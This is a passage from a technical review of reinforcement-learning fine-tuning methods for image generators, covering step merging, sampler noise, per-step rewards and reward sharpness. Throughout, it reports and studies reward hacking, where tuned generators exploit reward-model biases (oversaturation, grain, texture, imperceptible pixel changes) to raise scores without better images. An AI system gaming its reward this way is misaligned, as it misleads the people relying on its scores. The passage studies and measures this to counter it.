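Zhang and colleagues instead replace several consecutive steps with one long step that injects noise once. If the long step runs from $t_m$ to $t_{m-l}$, its noise has a standard deviation of

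$$\sigma_{t_m}\sqrt{t_m - t_{m-l}}.$$

With 16 equal steps, a single step from $t = 8/16$ adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.175, and merging four steps into one raises this to 0.35. The merged step adds about 40% more variance than the four separate steps would in total, because it uses the high noise level of its starting point throughout. It also follows the denoising path less accurately, because the network predicts the direction once instead of four times.

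For each low-noise step, the method merges just enough of the following steps to raise the entropy above a threshold, so the number of merged steps varies. The main experiments use a threshold of 2.2, but the paper defines the entropy scale only up to a constant factor.

Each merged step also has its own group of images, which start from the same noise and follow the same deterministic path up to that step. They then receive different random noise and finish deterministically. An image's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others' scores in its group, so any difference in score must come from that step.

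Merging contributes little to the final result. FLUX.1-dev started with an average HPSv2.1 score of 0.311. Training with HPSv2.1 as the reward raised it to 0.384 without merging and to 0.391 with merging. Always merging a fixed number of steps was worse than not merging, with scores of 0.382 for two steps, 0.374 for four and 0.337 for six.

### Training on early or late steps

The main evidence against training on late steps comes from four runs that each trained on a different set of the 16 denoising steps. All four used HPSv2.1 as the only reward.

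| Steps trained | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained FLUX.1-dev) | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.231 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 0.231 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 1.169 |

Training on the first eight steps gave the highest HPSv2.1 score, and adding the last eight lowered it from 0.391 to 0.366. This drop suggests that updates at late steps interfere with what the generator learns at early ones, since merely uninformative steps should have wasted computing time without lowering the score much.

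But training on late steps alone still raised HPSv2.1 by 0.046, more than half of the 0.080 gained with the first eight steps. ImageReward rose as much as it did with the first four steps, and twice as much as with all 16. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell by 0.007, compared with 0.033 for the first eight steps. HPSv2.1 must therefore have ranked images consistently enough at late steps for the generator to learn something from it.

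Zhang and colleagues attribute the unexpected CLIP scores to reward hacking, since training on HPSv2.1 alone tends to produce oversaturated images. That explanation also casts doubt on the ranking of the four runs, because HPSv2.1 is both the reward and the main measure of success. The first eight steps may just be where training can best exploit HPSv2.1's biases.

PickScore hardly differs between the runs, even though it was also trained to predict human preferences. Its largest change is 0.001, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 52.5%. Measurements of the same model vary by more than that between teams. For untrained FLUX.1-dev, Zhou and colleagues report a PickScore of 0.226 and the other team reports 0.231, although both used 400 test prompts from the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues also measured UnifiedReward, which fell from 3.621 before training to 3.487 after Granular-GRPO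 with HPSv2.1 as the only reward.

Adding CLIP as a second reward gave E-GRPO better results on the measures it was not trained on, with a PickScore of 0.237 and an ImageReward score of 1.494. Its HPSv2.1 score was slightly lower, at 0.382. Some reward hacking remained. For the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod", the tuned generator sometimes added human faces or humanoid shapes. A useful follow-up would be to repeat the comparison of early and late steps with both rewards and have people judge the images.

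The run on the first eight steps has the same scores as the complete E-GRPO method, so the researchers presumably used step merging in all four runs in the comparison. If so, the run on the last eight steps does not show the effect of the small amounts of noise that those steps normally inject.

### Why late steps can dominate the update

He and colleagues found a reason for late steps to interfere that does not depend on the reward model. GRPO makes a step with a positive advantage more probable by moving the centre of its Gaussian distribution toward the sample that the generator drew. If the distribution is narrow, a small movement changes the probability a lot, so the gradient is large. For a step at time $t$, the gradient is proportional to

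$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}\;\epsilon\;\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x_t, t)\;\hat{A},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random noise drawn at that step, before scaling. With 16 equal steps, the square root is 0.065 at $t = 15/16$ and 0.66 at $t = 2/16$. The late step therefore gets ten times the weight for the same advantage. With a time shift of 3, the corresponding ratio is about 24.

TempFlow-GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each step's contribution by its noise level, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. The square root then becomes $\Delta t$, so steps of equal length get equal weight. With a shift of 3, the late step in the example still gets 5.6 times the weight of the early one because it is longer.

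The correction helped most when the reward came from GenEval's object detector. After 1,200 training steps, it raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92. With PickScore as the reward, the full method, which also injects noise at one step at a time, ended about 1.7% above Flow-GRPO. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the weighting as heuristic and interprets the rest of the method as using several possible continuations to estimate which direction at a given step leads to a higher final score.

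In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, TempFlow-GRPO did well with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, scoring 0.382. With CLIP added, it scored 0.310, no better than the untrained generator. So the benefit of such methods may depend heavily on the implementation and the choice of rewards.

The derivation by He and colleagues also shows why a small score gap is not necessarily a meaningless one. If the injected noise is small enough, the score changes almost linearly with it:

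$$R(\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon) \approx R(0) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon^{\top} g.$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Halving the noise halves every score gap in the group, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. The update still points along $g$ on average, however small the gaps.

Whether this improves the images depends on $g$. At a late step, the direction may correspond to sharper eyes, or to a texture that raises the score without making the image better. The second case is bias, and drawing more images per group would only reproduce it more accurately. Noise in the scores would be a problem at late steps only if the irrelevant part of the score shrank more slowly than the part that reflects quality, which the variance measurements don't test.

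### Scores for individual steps

Flow-GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage. Several newer methods give each step its own reward. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, take the partly denoised samples before and after a step, finish both deterministically and score the results. The step's reward is the difference,

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the score of the image finished from the sample at step $t$, with steps counted down to zero.

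With PickScore and $a = 0.7$, every plotted sampling path had a negative reward at step 2, close to the end, so noise at this late step did change the score. The likely cause is visible noise that the sampler had too few steps left to remove. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a drop shared by the whole group doesn't affect the advantages, but it does mean the group contains no example of a change that improved the image.

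DenseGRPO therefore adjusts the noise level separately for each step. It raises the level slightly when about as many samples rise in score as fall, and lowers it otherwise. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore this way gave an average score of 24.64, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. Other preference and aesthetic scores also rose, but an image-quality score called DeQA fell from 4.22 to 4.06, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks.

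Scoring intermediate samples accurately takes a lot of compute. When Deng and colleagues finished each sample in a single step, the results were worse than with Flow-GRPO, probably because the reward model had to score crude images unlike those it was trained on. Finishing each sample with all its remaining steps worked best, but it increased the compute for 20 training steps from 11 to 19 GPU hours.

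In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) also reward each step for the change in score. On 256 prompts, the average size of the change in PickScore was large at early steps and small at late ones. They concluded that dividing by a separate standard deviation at each step "would artificially inflate noise in later steps", so they used one standard deviation for all steps of all images in the group.

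Suppose one image gains 0.5 points and another loses 0.5 at an early step, and at a late step one gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.01. Normalizing each step separately makes all four advantages 1 or −1. Joint normalization makes them about ±1.41 at the early step and ±0.03 at the late one. E-GRPO, Granular-GRPO and DenseGRPO all normalize each step separately, so a tiny gap can count as much as a large one. However, joint normalization also suppresses small changes that are real improvements.

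Another way to score individual steps is to train a reward model on noisy samples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*DRM*, 2026) built one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on the theory that a network able to generate good images has learned what they look like. They added varying amounts of noise to the two images in each preference pair and trained the network to predict which one people had chosen. On the finished images in the HPDv3 test set, it was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a version of HPSv3 of similar size.

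During fine-tuning, this model compares several candidates for the next sample directly, so the sampler doesn't have to finish them first. Standard GRPO took 2.5 times as many training steps to reach a given reward, but this model also computed the reward. Its accuracy on finished images is also weak evidence of how well it ranks these candidates, because they differ by the noise from a single step, whereas the pairs it was trained on were different images from the start.

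### What late steps can still change

The tendency of early steps to set the layout follows from how noise and images differ. Natural images have most of their power in low spatial frequencies, which carry large shapes, while random noise has equal power at all frequencies. Savani and colleagues express the ratio of signal to noise at frequency $f$ as

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|f|^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

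The first factor grows from 1/225 at $t = 15/16$ to 49 at $t = 2/16$. As it does, large shapes emerge from the noise first, then fine details. Yu and Lu later measured when the layout becomes fixed in several recent generators.

The most informative steps also depend on what the reward measures. In *Talk2Move*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor to move, resize or rotate objects, with rewards based on each object's measured position, size or orientation. They injected noise up to a given step, skipped to the end and recorded how much the reward varied. The variance was highest at step 4 of 10 for moving and resizing, and at step 10 for rotation.

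In the task of moving objects, stopping at step 4 instead of using all ten steps raised accuracy from 69.1% to 76.7% and halved the training time. The rotation result is only weak evidence that late steps can matter, because Tan and colleagues used just two to four input images to find the best step for each task, and some of the variance may come from errors in the network that estimates an object's orientation.

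To test when a tuned generator's advantage arises, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, switched between the tuned and original generators partway through denoising. The experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version tuned with Flow-GRPO, on 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot. When the tuned version took the first 8 of 40 steps and the original took the other 32, 89% of the gain in correct images remained. When the original took the first 8 steps and the tuned version took the rest, only 30% remained. Half of the gain was in place after 3.5 steps, when the noise level was still 0.97.

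The reward in that run was GenEval's object detector, not a preference model. Tuning helped most on prompts about position, which early steps largely determine. Bhatnagar also used a time shift of 3, so the first eight steps cover only $t = 1$ to $t = 0.92$. A generator tuned on HPSv2.1 could get more of its gain from later steps, because HPSv2.1 also responds to colour and texture. Repeating the switching experiment on such a generator, with people judging the images, would show how much of the gain comes from late steps and whether it is a gain in quality.

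## Sampling noise left in the images that get scored

Noise injected near the end of denoising may hardly change what a picture shows but still leave visible grain. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found such grain in the training images from Flow-GRPO's SDE sampler, and it got stronger as the sampler injected more noise. The reward model scores these grainy images, but users would never see them because people normally run the tuned generator with ODE sampling. Wang and Yu traced the grain to a mismatch in the arithmetic of each denoising step and proposed a replacement sampling method, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), that removes it.

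### Where the excess noise comes from

In flow matching, the noise level of a sample at time $t$, meaning the standard deviation of the noise it contains, should be $t$. From the network's prediction $v_\theta$, the sampler can estimate both the clean image and the noise:

$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta, \qquad \hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta.$$

A step of length $\Delta t$ leads to the time $s = t - \Delta t$, where the noise level should be $s$. An ODE step gets there by mixing the two estimates in the new proportions, $(1-s)\,\hat x_0 + s\,\hat x_1$. Written the same way, the SDE step is

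$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat x_0 + \Big(s - \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon.$$

It takes away some of the old noise $\hat x_1$ and adds fresh noise $\epsilon$. The two are independent, so their variances add up, and the total noise level is

$$\sqrt{\Big(s - \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2 + \sigma_t^2\Delta t} \;=\; \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t^2}{t} + \Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2}.$$

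The two extra terms on the right are positive whenever the sampler injects noise, so the noise level then exceeds $s$. Both terms contain $\Delta t^2$, so they are negligible with a thousand steps but not with the ten or fewer common in training.

In a step from $t = 0.5$ to $s = 0.4$, with ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, $\sigma_t$ is 0.7 and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of $0.7 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.221. The sampler reduces the old noise by 0.049, from 0.4 to 0.351. The combined noise is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2}$, or 0.415, which is above the scheduled 0.4. To keep the total at 0.4, the sampler should have cut the old noise to 0.333.

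The next step treats the sample as if its noise level were 0.4, so some of the excess noise can remain. The last step harms the image more visibly. It runs from $t = 0.1$ to $0$, where no noise should be left, but the formula gives a noise level of 0.079 (pure noise is 1), and there is no later step to remove it. A time shift of 3 makes the last step longer and raises the level to 0.22. With the same shift and 40 steps, it is still 0.055. These generators denoise a compressed version of the image, so the figures are not pixel values. DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma_t$ constant, and its mismatch is worst near the end of denoising.

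### How CPS matches the schedule

CPS borrows its rule from DDIM, an older sampler for diffusion models. It chooses the amounts of old and fresh noise so that their squares always add up to $s^2$:

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat x_0 + s\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\hat x_1 + s\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\epsilon.$$

The setting $\eta$ runs from 0, which gives ODE sampling, to 1, which replaces all the old noise. With $\eta = 0.7$, the step from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps 0.182 of old noise and adds 0.356 of fresh noise, which combine in quadrature to exactly 0.4. That is more fresh noise than the SDE step adds, so less exploration doesn't explain CPS's clean images. At the last step $s$ is zero, and both noise terms disappear.

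Wang and Yu trained generators with each sampler and evaluated them with ODE sampling. The SDE baseline was DanceGRPO for HPSv2 and Flow-GRPO for the other rewards.

| Generator and reward | Untuned | SDE | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| FLUX.1, HPSv2 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
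| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The PickScore leads of 0.35 and 0.39 correspond to predicted win rates of about 59%. On text rendering and GenEval, CPS mainly learned faster. Grain may disturb a text reader or an object detector less than a preference model, but both scores were also close to their maximum, leaving little room for a difference.

Besides the grain, the comparison also changes how much each sampling step counts in the update. The usual formula for a step's log-probability divides by $2\sigma_t^2$, which approaches zero at the end of CPS sampling. Wang and Yu dropped the division, which gives late steps less weight. CPS failed to converge without this change. When they made the same change to Flow-GRPO, it learned faster at first but ended with similar performance. The new weighting could therefore explain some of CPS's early speed, but probably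 not its higher final scores.

Simply turning the noise down doesn't work. On text rendering, both samplers did best at a noise setting of 0.7, and neither converged properly at 0.1.

### Inaccurate scores and rewarded texture

If grain lowers every score in a group equally, the advantages don't change, so grain does harm only when it changes some scores more than others. These differences may be random, or grain may raise scores as fine detail does, so that grainier images consistently get higher advantages.

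The training results above support the claim that grain makes scores less accurate, but only indirectly. There is much less evidence that reward models favour grain. Most of it comes from Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, a method that uses SDE sampling in a moving window of four steps and ODE sampling elsewhere. They report that in preliminary experiments grain could lead to reward hacking, with PickScore and HPSv2.1 favouring low-level texture over coherent structure, but they give no measurements.

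Li and colleagues then adopted CPS inside the window, and it made little difference. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.367 to 0.369, PickScore from 0.237 to 0.238 and ImageReward from 1.629 to 1.645. One likely reason is that MixGRPO's images already had little grain. With 25 denoising steps and 300 training iterations, at least ten ODE steps follow the window, and these can remove most of the excess noise.

A direct test would compare the scores of the same image finished with and without the leftover noise. If the grainy version scored higher, the reward model would be biased towards grain. If grain reordered the images in a group without raising their average score, it would only make the scores less accurate.

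### PRECISE and the limits of CPS

*PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the excess noise in a simple case where all the training data is one image. The clean image can then be recovered exactly from a perfect network's prediction, but each SDE step still leaves too much noise. This happens because the sampler computes the prediction once and holds it fixed throughout the step, although the injected noise changes what the network would predict.

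They also found a flaw in CPS. When a noisy sample could have come from several clean images, $\hat x_0$ is their average. This matters little in an ODE step because $\hat x_1$ contains an error in the opposite direction, and the two nearly cancel when the step is short. CPS replaces part of $\hat x_1$ with fresh noise, so the errors no longer cancel. The samples then vary less than they should, even though their noise level is right.

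PRECISE has the same form as CPS but replaces the fixed share $\cos(\eta\pi/2)$ with one that depends on the length of the step:

$$\rho = \left(\frac{s\,(1-t)}{t\,(1-s)}\right)^{\eta^2/2}.$$

The step keeps $s\rho$ of the old noise and adds $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of fresh noise. At the recommended $\eta = 1.5$, the step from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps 0.253 and adds 0.309. As steps get shorter, $\rho$ approaches 1 and each step replaces less noise, whereas CPS replaces the same share at any step length. The rule is exact if $\hat x_0$ stays constant during a step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, $\hat x_0$ changed somewhat, but the result of a PRECISE step was still about ten times closer to a reference computed with 400 small substeps than the result of a standard SDE step.

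Zou and colleagues trained that generator on PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2.1 together, with either 10 or 30 denoising steps. They did not train it on ImageReward.

| Sampler | PickScore, 10 steps | PickScore, 30 steps | ImageReward, 10 steps | ImageReward, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 23.23 | 1.627 | 1.528 |
| CPS | 23.67 | 23.29 | 1.607 | 1.542 |
| PRECISE | 23.75 | 23.42 | 1.615 | 1.548 |

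CPS leads Flow-GRPO on PickScore by 0.43 with 10 steps but by only 0.06 with 30. This fits the derivation, since fewer, longer steps leave more excess noise, but the 30-step runs also had only a third as many training iterations. On FLUX.2 Klein, with 20 steps, CPS scored 22.49 on PickScore, below Flow-GRPO's 22.59, while PRECISE reached 22.79.

With 10 steps, Flow-GRPO had the highest ImageReward score even though its images were grainy. The samplers that produced cleaner images increased their training rewards more than Flow-GRPO did, but this did not give them higher ImageReward scores.

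PRECISE needed 13.1–53.2% less training time than the earlier samplers to match their best scores on the training rewards. CPS had set all of those best scores, so the reduction measures PRECISE's improvement over CPS rather than the benefit of removing grain. Each configuration had only one training run, and no people judged the images.

### The reward gap between SDE and ODE samples

Even without grain, a generator tuned on SDE samples might do worse when people use it with ODE sampling. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, call the difference in average score the reward gap and prove an upper bound on it:

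$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[r(x^{\mathrm{ODE}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(x^{\mathrm{SDE}})]\,\Big| \;\le\; L_r\, C\, \max(\eta, \eta^2)\,\sqrt{1 + A}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the amount of injected noise, and 1 is the standard level for diffusion models. $L_r$ is the most the score can change per unit of change in the image, $A$ is an upper bound on the average size of the network's output, and $C$ depends on the noise schedule and on how abruptly that output changes.

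The bound limits the gap but doesn't show that it is small. For real reward models, $L_r$ may be very large, since tiny pixel changes can change the score a lot. The bound also applies to continuous time, and sampling in finite steps adds a separate error that causes the grain.

In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, SDE samples often scored higher than ODE samples. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. After 200 training steps, ODE and SDE samples averaged 21.11 and 21.28 at $\eta = 1.0$, 21.17 and 21.33 at $\eta = 1.2$, and 21.10 and 21.36 at $\eta = 1.5$. The sampler belongs to the DDIM family, whose noise level matches the schedule, so randomness alone evidently need not lower the score. In a test with FLUX.1 and MixGRPO, however, ODE samples had higher ImageReward scores.

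Sheng and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows as training improves the images. During a longer run at $\eta = 1.2$, the gap in ImageReward did fall, from 0.16 to 0.02 after 1,400 steps. But the gap in PickScore, the reward being optimized, stayed between 0.09 and 0.18 until training collapsed at step 1,476, when the gap jumped to 0.91.

### Varying the starting noise

Another way to avoid grain is to give up SDE sampling altogether. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, generate every image in a group with ODE sampling but start each from slightly different noise:

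$$\epsilon^{(i)} = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon^{*} + \sigma\,\delta^{(i)}.$$

All images in the group share $\epsilon^*$, and $\delta^{(i)}$ is fresh noise for image $i$. The correlation between any two starting points is $1 - \sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ controls how similar the images are.

ODE steps have no probabilities for GRPO to adjust, so the method constructs some. At each denoising step it picks one sample from the group as an anchor and assigns sample $i$ the probability

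$$\pi_i = \frac{\exp(-\|x_t^{(i)} - x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|x_t^{(k)} - x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2)},$$

where $x_t^{(\theta)}$ is the anchor as the current generator would produce it. Making a high-scoring sample more probable pulls the anchor toward it, and making a low-scoring one less probable pushes the anchor away.

He, Feng and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the only reward and varied $\sigma$. UnifiedReward served as an outside check.

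| $\sigma$ | Correlation of starting noise | HPSv2.1 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | – | 0.310 | 3.211 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.357 | 3.122 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.375 | 3.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.379 | 3.132 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.364 | 3.046 |

Unrelated starting points gave the lowest UnifiedReward rating. Li and colleagues likewise got worse results in MixGRPO when each image had its own starting noise, with an HPSv2.1 score of 0.342 instead of 0.367. Fine-tuning thus seems to work best when the images in a group are fairly similar, even though such images are harder to rank.

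### Errors that remain on clean images

In all four Neighbor GRPO runs, HPSv2.1 scores rose while UnifiedReward scores fell below those of the untuned generator. Sampling noise can't explain this, because ODE sampling leaves none in the images. HPSv2.1 evidently rewarded something in clean images that UnifiedReward did not.

Adding PickScore and ImageReward as training rewards helped more than clean sampling did. The UnifiedReward score reached 3.262 in a 25-step run with all three rewards, and 3.334 in an 8-step version with a more accurate ODE solver. In a study, 46 participants preferred Neighbor GRPO in 72% of comparisons with one baseline and 61% with the other. The methods differed in many ways besides grain, so these preferences don't show how much clean sampling contributed.

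Wang and Yu saw the same limits in their own images. With both CPS and SDE sampling, training on PickScore tended to add texture, and training on HPSv2 sharpened fine detail and changed the lighting. They acknowledge that "a higher reward score does not necessarily equate to superior image quality".

Li and colleagues also attribute reward hacking to the reward model. They reduce it after training by using the tuned generator for the early steps and the original generator for the rest. When the tuned generator ran only the first fifth of the steps, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.313 to 0.342, about half of the full gain. It reached 0.366 with the first four fifths and 0.369 with all the steps. The UnifiedReward score peaked at 3.411 with the first four fifths and fell to 3.378 with all the steps.

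## Tiny pixel changes that raise the score

Even in an image without sampling noise, a change too small to see can raise the score considerably if it has the right pattern. Fine-tuning is most likely to find such patterns when it uses the reward model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) link these patterns to reward hacking and propose RSA-FT, a remedy that leaves the reward model unchanged.

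### Following the gradient into the generator

GRPO uses only the score of each image. But PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are neural networks, so a computer can also work out how the score $r$ depends on every pixel of the image $x_0$, and from there how it depends on the generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r.$$

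Fine-tuning then moves the weights a small step in this direction. *ImageReward* introduced one such method, ReFL, which stops denoising at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the clean image in one jump, and follows the gradient back through that jump. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, which instead finishes denoising the image before scoring it. Following the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps raised the average HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.270 to only 0.303, probably because the gradients became very large. Using just the last step raised it to 0.347. A variant called DRaFT-LV, which also adds fresh noise to copies of the finished image and sums the gradients from denoising them, reached 0.354.

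These methods learn quickly because a gradient carries far more information than a single score. DRaFT-LV maximized an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO, which learns from scores alone. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports noticeable changes in FLUX images within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for GRPO. This efficiency also makes a reward model's errors easier to exploit.

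### How small changes add up

For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values, the score is approximately

$$r(x + \delta) \approx r(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x r(x).$$

If every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, all the terms are positive, and the score rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If moving any one of them by one brightness level out of 256 changes the raw HPSv2 score by 0.000000025, moving all of them in the right directions raises it by 0.020. Nobody could see the difference, but with a multiplier of 100, the reward model would predict that 88% of people prefer the new image.

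If each value instead moves up or down at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n} \times 0.000000025$, or about 0.00002. A change of that size is 887 times smaller than the aligned change and leaves the predicted preference almost exactly at 50%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes can fool image classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that to change a classifier's answer, random noise typically has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger than the most damaging change, provided the boundary between the classes is only slightly curved.

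CLIP, the basis of PickScore and HPSv2, has the same weakness. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports a test in which changing pixel values by at most 2/255 made CLIP score images of pure noise above successful edits. The changes were chosen to raise the scores of bad images and lower those of good ones. The test used a smaller CLIP model than PickScore and HPSv2 do, and preference training may have changed how much such changes affect their scores.

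Random noise doesn't always cancel out, however. A reward model can respond to the graininess itself once the noise is strong enough to see. CLIP preferred noisier versions of images up to a fairly high noise level. Simple, slight perturbations can also have very uneven effects. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that they changed CLIPScore, a score based on CLIP similarity, by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30.

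### Two ways to flatten the reward

Think of the score as the height of a surface above the space of possible images. The surface is sharp wherever a small step can change the height a lot. Kim and Sim replace the score with the lowest score found within a distance $\rho$ of the image:

$$\tilde r(x, c) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x + \delta, c).$$

A spike in the reward narrower than $\rho$ disappears because every image on it has a lower-scoring neighbour just beside it, while a broad hill keeps most of its height. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so RSA-FT approximates it with one step against the gradient, which it can take in two places.

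To perturb the image, RSA-FT generates $x_0$, computes the gradient of the score and shifts the image in the opposite direction:

$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)}{\|\nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)\|}.$$

It then scores $x_0 + \delta$ and uses the gradient at this point to update the generator, treating $\delta$ as a constant.

To perturb the generator's parameters, it takes a similar step in the space of weights:

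$$\epsilon_\theta = -\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}.$$

The slightly worse generator, with weights $\theta + \epsilon_\theta$, produces an image from the same starting noise. RSA-FT computes the gradient at these perturbed weights but applies the update to the original weights $\theta$. This step is borrowed from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method for finding weights that still perform well when changed slightly. The image perturbation can change pixels in any pattern, while the weight perturbation changes the image only in ways that small weight changes allow. The full method uses both perturbations and maximizes $r(x_0(\theta + \epsilon_\theta) + \delta, c)$.

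Neither perturbation requires retraining the reward model, because RSA-FT only changes the point at which it computes the gradient. A second expansion, with $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the score, shows why this helps:

$$\nabla r(x + \delta) \approx g - \rho\,\frac{H g}{\|g\|} = \nabla\big(r(x) - \rho\,\|g\|\big).$$

The perturbed gradient therefore raises the score while penalizing steepness. This penalty works only where the gradient changes over short distances. If the score were exactly linear around the image, $H$ would be zero and the perturbation would have no effect, even though tiny changes aligned with the gradient would still raise the score.

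There is some evidence that a model's gradient can change substantially between similar images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that classifiers are less linear along gradient-based directions than along random ones. Clark and colleagues tried to save time in DRaFT-LV by computing the pixel gradient once and reusing it for near-identical copies of the image. Training became unstable, which they suspect happened because the copies' gradients were too different.

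### Results with RSA-FT

Kim and Sim first tested whether sharpness is correlated with reward hacking. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured sharpness at different points in training as the drop in score after one step against the gradient. The larger the drop, the lower the images scored on PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations don't establish that sharpness causes hacking, since both could increase as training goes on.

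They then added RSA-FT to four gradient-based methods, including AlignProp and DRTune, which differ from DRaFT and ReFL mainly in which denoising steps they train. They used HPSv2 as the reward, and PickScore and ImageReward as outside checks. They counted it as hacking when the HPSv2.1 score rose while the other scores fell. The table gives PickScore followed by ImageReward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts. Before tuning, the model scored 20.55 and −0.069.

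| Method | Without RSA-FT | Image perturbed | Parameters perturbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 20.67 / 0.126 | 20.82 / 0.182 | 20.78 / 0.157 | 20.91 / 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 20.35 / 0.032 | 21.22 / 0.453 | 21.43 / 0.511 | 21.53 / 0.528 |
| ReFL | 21.96 / 0.794 | 22.01 / 0.868 | 22.01 / 0.882 | 22.13 / 0.932 |
| DRTune | 21.91 / 0.842 | 21.83 / 0.878 | 21.83 / 0.853 | 21.92 / 0.903 |

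The combination did best in every row, but the gain varied widely. AlignProp's PickScore rose by 1.18, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 76%. The predicted win rate was 54% for ReFL and barely above 50% for DRTune. Each perturbation alone lowered DRTune's PickScore.

There was also little reward hacking for RSA-FT to remove. Without RSA-FT, only AlignProp had a lower PickScore than the untuned generator on the prompts in the table. On DrawBench, a second set of prompts, both DRaFT-LV and AlignProp had lower PickScores, but by no more than 0.06. ImageReward still rose in all three cases. Adding RSA-FT raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, even further, for example from 26.9 to 28.3 with DRaFT-LV (scores multiplied by 100). If RSA-FT only removed gains from hacking, this reward should have fallen or stayed the same. RSA-FT may therefore work partly by helping the generator apply what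 it has learned to new prompts, which is the usual purpose of sharpness-aware minimization.

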